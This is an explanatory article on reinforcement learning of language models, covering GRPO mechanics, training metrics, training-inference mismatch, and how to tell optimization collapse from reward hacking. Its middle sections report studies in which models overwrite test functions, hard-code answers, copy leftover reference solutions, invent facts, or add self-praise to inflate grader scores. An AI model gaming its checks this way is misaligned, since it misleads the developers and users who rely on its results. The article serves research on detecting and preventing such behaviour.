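# Telling optimization failures apart from reward hacking in reinforcement learning of language models

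## What does a reward curve measure, and why can different failures look the same?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model answers a question, a program or a second model scores the answer, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use this method after the model has learned to predict text, mostly to improve its math, programming and tool use. The reward curve, the main record of a training run, plots the average score against the number of training steps. If the curve jumps or falls over a short stretch of training, the model may have found a flaw in the scoring, or the training process may have gone wrong while the scoring was sound. These problems need different fixes, and engineers often can't tell from the curve alone which fix to make.

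### The training loop

In this field the model under training goes by the name *policy*. A *rollout* is one response that the policy samples during training, or one whole multi-step episode, such as a series of web searches that ends in an answer. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training runs that broke, divides one pass through the loop into six stages:

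1. The trainer draws a batch of prompts from a dataset.
2. The policy samples a group of rollouts for each prompt. The system records the probability that the policy gave to each token, the word or word fragment that a language model writes at each step.
3. A grader scores every rollout. In mathematics this is usually a program that compares the final answer with a stored one, and in coding a set of tests.
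4. The trainer converts scores into *advantages*, which express how much better or worse a rollout did than a baseline.
5. The trainer computes a loss from the advantages and the token probabilities.
6. The optimizer moves the weights a small step.

The new weights then produce the next batch of rollouts. Most systems sample with one program and update with another, so they must copy the weights across after each update. Verma counts this copying as a hidden seventh stage. Numerical differences between the two programs can damage a run, and so can training on rollouts that are several updates old.

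*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now a widely used form of this loop. The training run used about 144,000 mathematics questions, with 64 responses sampled for each question and one update after each round of sampling. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

### From scores to weight changes

Training tries to maximize the expected reward

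$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{q,\;o\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\big[R(o)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $q$ for a prompt, $o$ for a response, $\pi_\theta(o\mid q)$ for the probability that the policy gives that response, and $R(o)$ for the grader's score. The grader usually has no derivative, but the probabilities do. Since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the derivative of $J$ is itself an average over sampled responses, as the blog post *grpo loss* (2026) derives in a few lines:

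$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(o)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\big].$$

This is the REINFORCE gradient. The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)$ is the direction in weight space that makes response $o$ more probable, and the score $R(o)$ scales the update in that direction. The task enters the formula only through $R(o)$, so a wrong answer that the grader scores 1 gets the same weight as a right answer scored 1.

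Raw scores give a noisy signal. A model may solve one question nine times in ten and another once in ten, yet a success earns 1 on both. Subtracting a baseline $b$ that does not depend on the response reduces the noise and leaves the average gradient alone, because the probabilities of all responses sum to 1 and the derivative of a constant is zero. The simplest choice, which RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* writes out in code, is the average reward of the batch. GRPO compares each response with the others for the same prompt. For $G$ responses with scores $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

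$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma+\delta},\qquad \bar r=\frac1G\sum_{j}r_j,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac1G\sum_{j}(r_j-\bar r)^2 .$$

The small constant $\delta$ prevents division by zero. *DeepSeekMath* omits it from the formula, but later papers such as *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) include it.

For example, a group of four responses with scores 0, 1, 0, 1 has a mean of 0.5. Every score lies 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Ignoring $\delta$, each failure gets $(0-0.5)/0.5=-1$ and each success gets $(1-0.5)/0.5=+1$. The update raises the probability of the two successes and lowers that of the two failures.

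If all four responses score 1, the mean is 1, every numerator is 0, and the standard deviation is 0. With the constant in the denominator, each advantage is $0/\delta=0$; without it, the division is $0/0$ and the program has to treat the group as a special case. Each advantage multiplies the gradient of its own response, so this group contributes no reward signal. Four scores of 0 have the same effect, so there is no reward signal from a group of four correct solutions, four failures or four successful cheats. This happens because the baseline is the group's own mean. Against a batch average of 0.5, each of the four 1s would have had an advantage of +0.5. *RePO* (2025) notes that groups with identical scores are common when tasks are too easy or too hard, and when the policy's outputs have lost their variety.

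When only one of eight responses succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation $\sigma$ is about 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4. Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare behavior that scores well, whether it is a new skill or a trick. According to *grpo loss*, many implementations no longer divide by $\sigma$, because doing so gives too much weight to very easy and very hard questions.

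One batch of rollouts may have to serve several updates, and after the first of them the policy differs from the version that wrote the rollouts. The trainer corrects for the difference with an *importance ratio*, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one:

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}.$$

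Here $o_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of response $i$, and $o_{i,<t}$ is the text before it. GRPO maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big)\right],$$

where $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in the response, $\varepsilon$ sets the clipping range, $D_{i,t}$ estimates how far the policy has moved from a frozen reference model, usually its own starting point, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

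*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the clipping. With the suggested $\varepsilon=0.2$ and a positive advantage, raising a token's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value no longer increases the objective, so the reward gradient for that token becomes zero. With a negative advantage, the same happens when the probability falls below 0.8 times its old value. The objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, so clipping limits changes only in the direction the advantage favors. If a token with advantage −1 has risen to five times its old probability, its term stays at −5 instead of being capped, and the gradient still pushes the probability back down.

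### Why a loss near zero does not mean that learning has finished

The trainer logs the negative of this objective as the *loss*. A loss near zero can occur whether or not the policy is improving, unlike in supervised learning, where it usually means that the model fits its data.

On the first update after sampling, the current and old policies are identical, so every ratio equals 1. For the earlier group with scores 0, 1, 0, 1, the reward part of the objective is then $(-1+1-1+1)/4=0$, and the logged loss contains only the penalty $\beta D$. The gradient of the reward part is generally not zero, because each advantage multiplies a different direction in weight space. In the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a user logged a divergence $D$ of 0.0004 to 0.0006. At *DeepSeekMath*'s $\beta$ of 0.04, the resulting loss is about 0.00002, which appears as zero in a log with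 four decimal places. Someone replying in the thread concluded that the model was still training.

A batch of unanimous groups also gives a reward loss of zero, and here the reward gradient does vanish. The model may still be learning from other batches, though. Verma trained a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition mathematics and saw zero reward and exactly zero loss on about 70% of steps. Verma had drafted an order to stop the run before rereading the remaining steps, where groups were mixed, the mean reward was 0.48 and the model was learning steadily.

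OpenAI's *Extra Material*, part of a course on reinforcement learning, explains that the policy-gradient loss has the right gradient only at the current weights and on data from the current policy. An optimizer can drive the loss toward minus infinity on one batch while the policy's performance gets much worse.

### What the dashboard quantities measure

Engineers track several other metrics alongside the reward. NVIDIA's training software exports reward, KL divergence, loss, entropy, response length and gradient norm, and most tools log a similar set.

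| Quantity | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Mean reward | Average grader score over the rollouts in a batch |
| Within-group reward spread | Standard deviation of the scores for one prompt, averaged over prompts |
| Loss | Negative of the training objective on the current batch |
| Gradient norm | Length of the gradient vector, before the optimizer rescales it into a weight change |
| Clip fraction | Share of importance ratios that reach the clipping limits |
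| Entropy | Spread of the next-token distribution, $-\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$ over possible tokens $a$; low values mean that outputs vary little |
| KL divergence | Distance between two policies' distributions: the average of $\log(\pi_1/\pi_2)$ over text sampled from $\pi_1$ |
| Response length | Average number of tokens in a rollout |
| Held-out score | Result on tasks, and preferably with a grader, that training did not use |

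The label "KL" can refer to different quantities. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* uses it for the divergence between the policy and the frozen reference model, which measures total drift since the start of training. RLinf's *Training Metrics* uses it for an approximate KL between the old and new policies, which measures how far recent updates have moved the policy. A policy can drift far from the reference model through many small updates, so the first KL can climb while the second stays low.

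The spread of rewards within each group shows how much of a batch the model can learn from. verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, written for image-generating diffusion models, suggests that when more than half the groups persistently have zero spread, the reward has saturated or the tasks are badly matched to the model. The same calculation applies to language models, but the threshold would have wrongly flagged Verma's 32-billion-parameter run, which was healthy.

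The held-out score comes closest to what the designers care about. In one of Verma's runs, a search agent's training reward held at 0.50 while its exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. But the grader for a held-out test can also fail. Verma's first evaluation of another model cut off its reasoning after 512 tokens and graded an intermediate number as its answer. The model looked broken, but on a repaired test it scored 90.5%, compared with 89.5% before training.

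### One number for many kinds of behavior

The score that training maximizes is a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for what the designers want. An *exploit* is a behavior that earns proxy reward through a flaw in the grader or the environment without doing the intended task. *Reward hacking* occurs when training makes the model use an exploit more often. The optimizer may be working correctly when this happens, because the exploit does raise $J$.

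*Optimization instability* is a failure of the update process, such as biased, noisy or oversized gradients, and it can happen even when the grader has no flaw. For example, Schulman and colleagues trained policies on seven simulated robot tasks and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With clipping at 0.2, the average score was 0.82. With no clipping or other penalty, it was −0.39, because the updates left the policy far worse than random on one task.

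The word *collapse* describes the shape of a reward curve without specifying the cause. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an abrupt, severe drop in mean reward on training rollouts, with validation accuracy as supporting evidence. The paper also notes that when prompts and sampling settings are fixed, each snapshot of the policy has a single expected reward, and the batch averages scatter around it. A reward curve is therefore a series of noisy estimates, each for a slightly different policy.

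A reward curve plots mean reward, so policies that behave very differently can produce the same point on it. For example, three policies could each have a mean reward of 0.5. The first always solves half of the prompts and never solves the others, so every rollout in a group gets the same reward and GRPO gets no learning signal from it. The second solves each prompt half of the time. In groups of eight, its rollouts all get the same reward less than 1% of the time, so nearly every prompt provides a learning signal. The third solves nothing, but earns reward on half of its rollouts by triggering a bug in the grader.

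Changes in the curve are just as ambiguous. A jump can come from a new skill, an exploit or an easier batch of prompts. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) lists badly tuned settings, a misspecified reward, reward hacking and numerical differences between the sampling and training programs as possible causes of a collapse. Other training metrics can be ambiguous too. Verma interprets a sudden rise in KL to the reference model as a sign of either reward hacking or instability. A within-group reward spread of zero can mean that the task is solved, that it is impossible, or that the policy has begun to repeat itself.

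Some faults are neither optimization failures nor reward hacking. On a small arithmetic puzzle, Verma's first run limited responses to 256 tokens. Every rollout ran past the limit, so the grader never received a finished answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, about 3% of rollouts were cut short and the reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3. A grader can also mark a correct answer wrong, for instance by rejecting "1/2" because the stored answer is "0.5". This grader flaw is not an exploit, because the model gains nothing from it.

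A wrong diagnosis can lead to more failed runs and a worse grader. If oversized updates cause a collapse but the engineer blames the grader, they may make the grader stricter. It may then start to reject correct answers, and its scores will no longer be comparable with the old ones. The update process is still faulty, so the next run can collapse too. The engineer may then change the grader again, moving it further from the original, which was sound.

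The opposite mistake is to restart with a lower learning rate when the policy had found a real exploit. The flaw is still in $R(o)$, and any rollout that exploits it will again earn a positive advantage whenever others in its group fail. A slower run may not find the exploit before the compute budget runs out, and the engineer will then think the lower learning rate fixed the problem. If the team also deletes the old rollouts, it loses the transcripts that could have shown where the grader was broken.

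## What does the reward curve look like when a model has really found an exploit?

Researchers have trained language models on graders with flaws that they either planted or discovered during the run. A second, more reliable measurement shows what the model was doing at each point on the reward curve. In these runs, the proxy reward usually climbs while true performance stalls or falls, but how suddenly it climbs varies widely.

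The idea that hacking sets in abruptly goes back to *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which compared agents of different capability trained on flawed rewards in simulated tasks such as traffic control. Past a certain capability threshold, some agents behaved in a qualitatively different way, and their true performance dropped sharply. Because this threshold separates weaker agents from stronger ones, it doesn't imply that a single agent's reward will jump during training.

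### One loophole shared by every problem

The clearest jump in reward comes from a coding task that Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built around a single loophole for *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on 992 medium and hard LeetCode problems. A response earns 0.5 if its code compiles and another 3.0 if it passes all the tests. The prompt mentions that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution, but doesn't show the function or suggest changing it. If the response defines its own `run_tests()`, Python runs that version instead of the real one, so a function that does nothing earns the full 3.5.

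In the team's first experiments with this task, in 2025, the model used or tried to use the loophole in only 0.09% of responses before training. Hacking took over after about 80 to 100 steps in every run. After 200 steps, the trained model hacked 79% of the time on held-out problems, meaning its code failed the real tests but passed its own. In another 14% of cases, it solved the problem but also overwrote the tests. The evaluation used other names for the test function, so the model had learned more than just writing the string `run_tests`. The 2026 paper repeated the training with ten random seeds and 400 steps, and the model learned to hack in all ten runs.

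The scoring rule gives a rough idea of the reward curve. About 20% of responses were correct at the start, so if nearly all the code compiled, the mean reward began near $0.5+0.2\times3=1.1$. By the time hacking began, the model was legitimately solving about 35% of problems, which corresponds to a mean reward of about 1.55. If every response then passes by overwriting the tests, the mean reward reaches 3.5, so the exploit can add about four times as much reward as the legitimate improvement before it.

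True correctness fell after the model discovered the loophole. In some of the early runs, the model went from overwriting the tests and also solving the problem to only overwriting the tests. Both kinds of response receive a reward of 3.5, so once every response in a group overwrites the tests successfully, GRPO gives no advantage to those that also solve the problem.

### Why a rare exploit can take over quickly

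At a rate of 0.09%, an attempt at the exploit appears about once every four steps in batches of 256 responses. Most of these attempts may fail, but when one succeeds on a problem that the other 15 responses in its group get wrong, that response's advantage is $\sqrt{15}\approx3.9$. If eight of the others had solved the problem honestly, its advantage would have been only about 0.9.

A simplified model shows how this leads to a sudden climb. Suppose the policy uses the exploit with probability $p$ and otherwise fails, and that $p$ is a logistic function of one adjustable weight $z$, so that $dp/dz=p(1-p)$. In a large group, the standard deviation of pass-or-fail scores is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. After GRPO divides by it, the average push on $z$ is also proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Multiplying the two gives

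$$\frac{dp}{dt}\propto\big[p(1-p)\big]^{3/2}.$$

At $p=0.5$ the exploit spreads about 127 times faster than at $p=0.01$, and it slows again as $p$ approaches 1. The reward curve is therefore flat for a long time, then steep, then flat again. The same equation applies to a rare but genuine skill, so you can't identify an exploit from this shape.

A model is less likely to learn an exploit when it can already solve many of the problems honestly, as the two advantages above suggest. When Wong and colleagues switched to an easier set of problems, on which the model started at 49% correct, it learned to hack in only six of ten runs, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of the easy runs changed little. A smooth reward curve therefore doesn't prove that the grader is sound, because the loophole was open throughout the four runs in which the model never learned to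 exploit it.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 305 runs with the same loophole, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. It dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hacked. Its hacking rates include failed attempts to weaken the tests and correct solutions that came with weakened tests, so they aren't directly comparable with the 79% above. A model that hacked more before training didn't necessarily reach the onset sooner. The learning rate and the order of the problems also affected the onset, and sampling more rollouts per problem could bring it forward. Training on easy problems first led to earlier hacking than many other orders did. *SimHack* suggests this is because the hard problems are left for the end, when few honest solutions can compete with the exploit.

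The exploit can appear in the transcripts well before the reward jumps. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) describes three phases in coding runs where the model could rewrite the tests. The model first tried to hack and failed, then went back to solving problems legitimately, and later returned to hacking and succeeded. An engineer who read only rollouts from the middle phase would have missed the hacking.

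Deng and colleagues also did 20 training runs with a different loophole, in which code earned full reward for passing just the examples printed in the prompt. In one response to a grid-coloring problem, the code returned the right numbers for three particular grid sizes and 0 for every other grid. Hard-coding like this was at first much rarer than flawed but genuine attempts that happened to pass the examples, but it came to dominate as training went on.

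### When the true score is itself misleading

Wong and colleagues built another task in which the model writes one-paragraph biographies of famous people. The grader adds up scores for detail, correctness and quality, with a penalty for overly simple sentences. The detail score depends on the number of factual claims, and the correctness score is the share of claims that a Wikipedia extract supports. The team doubled the weight on detail to create the loophole. The model learned to pad its biographies with invented dates, places and awards.

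| Average on held-out prompts | Before training | Trained with equal weights | Trained with double weight on detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Correctness | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Quality | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.39 |

The proxy reward rose from 1.26 to 2.42 while correctness halved. The equally weighted total, which the team used to measure performance, still rose from 0.96 to 1.46. Someone who tracked only that total would have thought the model was improving and missed the problem, which is visible in the separate correctness score.

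### Runs with a known onset

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, designed their reward so that they could date the start of hacking. Their tasks were open-ended, so a language model acted as judge and scored each response against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A second judge checked for one irrelevant feature, such as a particular word or a passage in which the response praises itself. The training reward was

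$$J_{\text{proxy}}=J_{\text{clean}}+0.5\,b,$$

where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is the rubric score and $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The gap between the average proxy and clean scores is therefore half the share of responses with the feature. A gap of 0.25 means that half of the responses have it.

The team dated the onset to the first step at which this gap and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature both passed set thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and chose the most common step. The result depends somewhat on the thresholds. For one run, the possible onsets ranged from step 301 to step 443. The clean score also comes from a language model, which may have biases of its own.

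Qwen3-4B was trained with four features on each of two datasets, one about following instructions and one about health. It hacked the reward in six of the eight runs.

| Rewarded feature | Onset, instruction data | Onset, health data |
|---|---|---|
| Specific words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Blessing phrases | No hacking | Step 68 |
| Specific format | Step 301 | No hacking |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | Step 460 |

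In these runs, the proxy score kept climbing after the exploit began, while the clean score fell or leveled off. Features that already tended to occur in good responses during the first 60 steps took hold earlier. This may be because training reinforced them along with the good answers, but six runs are few to judge by.

In five of the six runs, use of the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the onset. The exception was the format feature, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses, and changing the size of the bonus barely affected that pace. When asked directly to produce the format, Qwen3-4B succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with 95% or more for the other features. Use of an exploit can therefore rise slowly when the exploit is hard for the model to carry out.

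In separate tests, all three hacked runs scored below the run trained on the clean reward. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training on the clean reward, and between 23.7 and 27.3 after the hacked runs. On the health benchmark, it scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training on the clean reward. The self-praise run fell to 36.1, but the other two hacked runs ended at 43.2 and 44.4, so they would have looked like modest successes on this benchmark if compared only with the original model.

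### Do the reward gains come from the cheating?

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether reward gains and cheating occur in the same responses. They trained models that answer questions about images and must refuse the risky ones. A much larger model judged whether each response was a hack. The *reward hacking rate* (RHR) is the share of all responses that the judge labels as hacks. The *newly rewarded failure rate* (NRFR) is the same share among responses that earn more proxy reward than the response of the model before reinforcement learning:

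$$\text{NRFR}=\Pr\big[\text{hack}\mid r(y_{\text{after}})>r(y_{\text{before}})\big].$$

If the reward gains were unrelated to hacking, the two rates would be about equal. The NRFR was higher in several settings, for both the smallest model (2 billion parameters) and the largest (32 billion). The authors conclude that reinforcement learning actively creates failures. Their measure supports the weaker claim that the gains are concentrated in hacked responses, because it doesn't check whether the earlier model's response to the same question was also a hack.

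With a reward that scored only the form of the response and favored refusals, the judge labeled 42.6% of the smallest model's responses as hacks. Their quality fell by about one point on a ten-point scale while the reward rose. But true performance didn't always fall. When the team trained a model on questions about charts and rewarded only the format of its answers, the reward grew 4.7-fold and accuracy grew 1.1-fold.

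*Maco-RL* (2026) contains a similar comparison from a run with an accidental flaw. A model being trained to write software found leftover copies of the reference solutions, for example in build folders and package archives. On one set of tasks, it did this in 12.33% of all rollouts but in 42.84% of the rollouts that earned a positive reward. These figures imply that at most $12.33/42.84\approx29\%$ of rollouts earned a positive reward, so an engineer who waited for the reward to approach its maximum before suspecting an exploit would have missed this one.

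### A search agent that got worse before its reward collapsed

The search agent in Verma's book got worse more slowly, its accuracy falling while its reward held steady. The reward was the sum of five terms, all of which counted whether or not the answer was right. One measured the overlap between the agent's answer and the stored answer, another was a bonus for answers whose words appeared in the retrieved passages, and the other three were penalties for using too many tools, repeating searches and writing malformed tool calls. By step 1,000 the agent had learned to look careful and efficient, scoring about 88% on the bonus for using retrieved text and making about one search per question, while answering fewer questions correctly.

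Verma's account of the timing is inconsistent. The text describes the reward as still rising at step 1,302 while accuracy fell. But the book's timeline shows that accuracy had already dropped by step 1,000, and that the training score collapsed at step 1,302 as responses reached the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and the score collapsed again at step 1,416.

Verma blames the structure of the reward for both the falling accuracy and the collapse. The evidence is stronger for the falling accuracy. Verma changed the reward so that the four extra terms shrank to zero when the answer was completely wrong, and reports that the hacking stopped. The collapse is harder to explain this way, because a later run without this change got worse but didn't collapse, while a run that rewarded only correctness collapsed. Optimization instability may therefore have contributed to the collapse of a run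 in which the model was also hacking the reward.

### Hacking without a jump

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes a mostly unsuccessful attempt to produce reward hacking. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type had its own flawed grader, and a secure grader showed what the score should have been. The group trained Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, and varied the settings and the mix of exploits. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one example run, the gap between the flawed and secure graders' scores grew about one-fifth as fast as the reward.

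Even that gap overstated the hacking. Many of the apparent hacks were honest attempts with bugs, which failed the secure grader but passed flawed graders that ran too few tests. When two graders disagree, one of them is wrong, but someone still has to read the code to see whether the model exploited the flaw.

The `run_tests()` experiments used the same model family, and hacking took over within about 100 steps. One likely reason for the difference is that a single trick worked on every problem in those experiments, so a success on one problem made the trick more likely on all the others. With 26 exploits, the model would have to learn a more general tendency to look for flaws. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models don't readily generalize this way. It fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's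 GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5%.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) also found that models trained identically differed greatly in how much they hacked, with larger and coding-specialized models hacking more. A grader that worked with one model may therefore fail with another.

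### Features of the known cases

| Feature | How common | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward outpaces true performance | Every case | Partly true by definition, since researchers use this gap to identify hacking. It was small and slow to grow in EleutherAI's runs. |
| Changed text or behavior | Every case where the exploit spread | Overwritten tests, invented facts, self-praise, needless refusals, copied solutions. |
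| Falling true score | Some | It fell in the `run_tests()` runs, the search agent and the correctness score for biographies. Accuracy on charts rose slightly. |
| Jump in reward | Some | Clearest with `run_tests()`. The format exploit spread slowly, and EleutherAI saw no jump. |
| Early saturation, with reward near its maximum | Some | Possible with `run_tests()`, where one trick earned full reward on every problem. The search agent's reward stood at 0.50, and at most 29% of the *Maco-RL* rollouts earned a positive reward. |
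| Split rewards for the same prompt | Some, and temporary | With a pass-or-fail grader, a group splits when only some of its rollouts use the exploit successfully and the rest fail. The split disappears once all of them succeed. |

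## How do differences between the sampling and training engines bring down the reward?

Reward can collapse even when the grader is sound and the model has found no exploit. One cause is a difference between the program, or *engine*, that samples rollouts and the engine that updates the weights. The two load identical weights but assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. This *training–inference mismatch* biases the updates, and in some runs the bias is large enough to make the policy's performance collapse.

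Two reports from 2025 drew attention to the problem. In August, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared a 32-billion-parameter model's token probabilities in vLLM, an open-source engine for fast text generation, and in FSDP, a PyTorch tool for training a model across many GPUs. For a few tokens, vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP gave 0. In September, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) described four failed GRPO runs that trained a 14-billion-parameter model to solve problems with tools. After a period of steady learning, the gradient norm exploded and the reward collapsed. The usual fixes didn't help, and even the runs that made only one update per batch of rollouts failed, so the team suspected the engines. The team has since revised the report to limit its claims to the runs that support them.

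### Why identical weights give different probabilities

Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits and round after each operation, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of addition. BF16, the 16-bit format that most developers use for training, has no number between 1 and about 1.0078. If you add 0.003 to 1 twice, you get 1, because each result rounds back down. If you add the two small numbers together first, the total of 1.006 rounds up to 1.0078. GPU programs usually keep running sums in a more precise format, which reduces the errors, but a language model does billions of additions per token and carries the errors from layer to layer.

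The order of addition depends on the *kernel*, the GPU routine that performs an operation such as matrix multiplication. Training and sampling engines use different kernels because they do different work, and a single engine can also switch kernels when its batch size changes. According to vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, kernels for large batches mostly divide the work by response, while kernels for small batches divide the work within a response. The probability of a token can therefore depend on how many other requests the engine is handling. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), the company Thinking Machines identified these changes in batch size as the main reason language models give different answers to the same prompt. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) notes that the variation persists at temperature 0, where the model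 always picks its most likely token.

The number of GPUs also affects the order of addition, because GPUs that share a matrix multiplication each sum their own part before combining the results. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* addresses this difference with kernels that add in the same order on any number of GPUs.

The sampling engine also has to generate tokens one at a time, whereas the training engine can process a finished response all at once. Some recent model designs use different algorithms for these two tasks. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) compared two algorithms for Gated DeltaNet, a layer used in such designs. Without rounding, the algorithms would give identical outputs, but in practice their outputs differed by as much as 0.25.

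Some teams accept a wider gap between the engines in order to sample faster. They sample in FP8, an 8-bit format, and train in BF16. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) found that this mismatch grows with the size of mixture-of-experts models.

Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive to these differences because they route each token through only a few of their subnetworks, called experts. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can change which one the model uses, which changes the input to every later layer. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared two engines at 6,000 positions in text from Qwen1.5-MoE. On average, the engines chose different sets of experts in 3.69 of the model's 24 layers, and they chose the same experts in every layer at only 8% of positions. Among the most likely next tokens,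 9.87% had log-probabilities that differed between the engines by more than 0.5, compared with 0.003% in a model without experts.

Routing differences at the same position don't explain the whole difference. Where the engines agreed on every expert, the log-probability differences were still about three times as spread out as in the model without experts. The engines may have picked different experts for earlier tokens, which would affect later positions, but the measurements couldn't isolate that effect.

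### How on-policy training becomes off-policy

Let $p_t$ be the probability that the training engine gives to a sampled token, and $q_t$ the probability that the sampling engine gave it under the same weights. The per-token gap is

$$\delta_t=\log p_t-\log q_t .$$

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* tracked this gap during a GRPO run with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The gap's average size was small in each batch, but for some tokens it came close to 1, meaning one engine's probability was about 2.7 times the other's. In an example from an 8-billion-parameter model, the sampling engine wrote "The problem states that", but the training engine's most likely continuation after "states" was a colon and a blank line.

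Training is *on-policy* when the rollouts come from the same policy that the trainer is updating. Write $\mu_\theta$ for the sampling engine's policy and $\pi_\theta$ for the training engine's. REINFORCE then follows

$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mu_\theta}\big[R(o)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\big],$$

which is generally the gradient of the expected reward only if $\mu_\theta=\pi_\theta$. Otherwise the run is off-policy, even if it makes one update per batch and copies the weights perfectly.

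The mismatch also undermines the usual case for subtracting a baseline, which relies on $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averaging to zero over responses from $\pi_\theta$. Over responses from $\mu_\theta$, the average is

$$\sum_o\big[\mu_\theta(o\mid q)-\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\big]\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q),$$

which is usually not zero. The choice of baseline therefore affects the direction of the average update as well as its noise.

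Small gaps add up because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. If the gaps in log probability are independent and typically about 0.01 per token, their sum over 8,000 tokens would typically be about $0.01\times\sqrt{8000}\approx0.9$, so the engines would disagree about the probability of the whole response by a factor of about 2.4. *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that for pass-or-fail rewards the error in the average gradient is at most $C\,T^2$, where $T$ is the response length and $C$ depends on the largest per-token mismatch. Doubling the length quadruples this limit, although the actual error may be far below it.

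### Why the same disagreement looks bigger on an unlikely token

To correct the mismatch, the trainer can multiply each token's gradient by

$$k_t=\frac{p_t}{q_t}=e^{\delta_t}.$$

Unlike GRPO's $\rho$, this importance ratio compares two engines with the same weights.

Yu and colleagues found that $k$ mixes the size of the disagreement with the model's confidence in the token. To separate them, they measured the disagreement in log-odds. Leaving out the subscript $t$,

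$$\varepsilon=\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Taking exponentials gives $e^{\varepsilon}=\dfrac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)}$. Multiplying by $1-p$ gives $\dfrac{p(1-q)}{q}=\dfrac pq-p$, and adding $p$ gives

$$k=p+(1-p)e^{\varepsilon}.$$

If the engines disagree by $\varepsilon=1$ in log-odds, the ratio is $k=0.9+0.1\times2.718\approx1.17$ for a token that the training engine gives a probability of 0.9, and $k=0.1+0.9\times2.718\approx2.55$ for one it gives a probability of 0.1. A rule that limits ratios above 2 would limit only the unlikely token's ratio, even though the engines disagree equally about both tokens. For a token with $p=0.99$, the ratio wouldn't reach 2 until $\varepsilon$ reached about 4.6.

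Yu and colleagues checked this on about 12 million tokens from the mixture-of-experts model. Across confidence levels, the typical size of $\varepsilon$ varied by a factor of 1.8, while the typical size of $\log k$ varied by a factor of about 320,000. A fixed limit on $k$ therefore mostly affects tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

### Runs that differ only in the sampling engine

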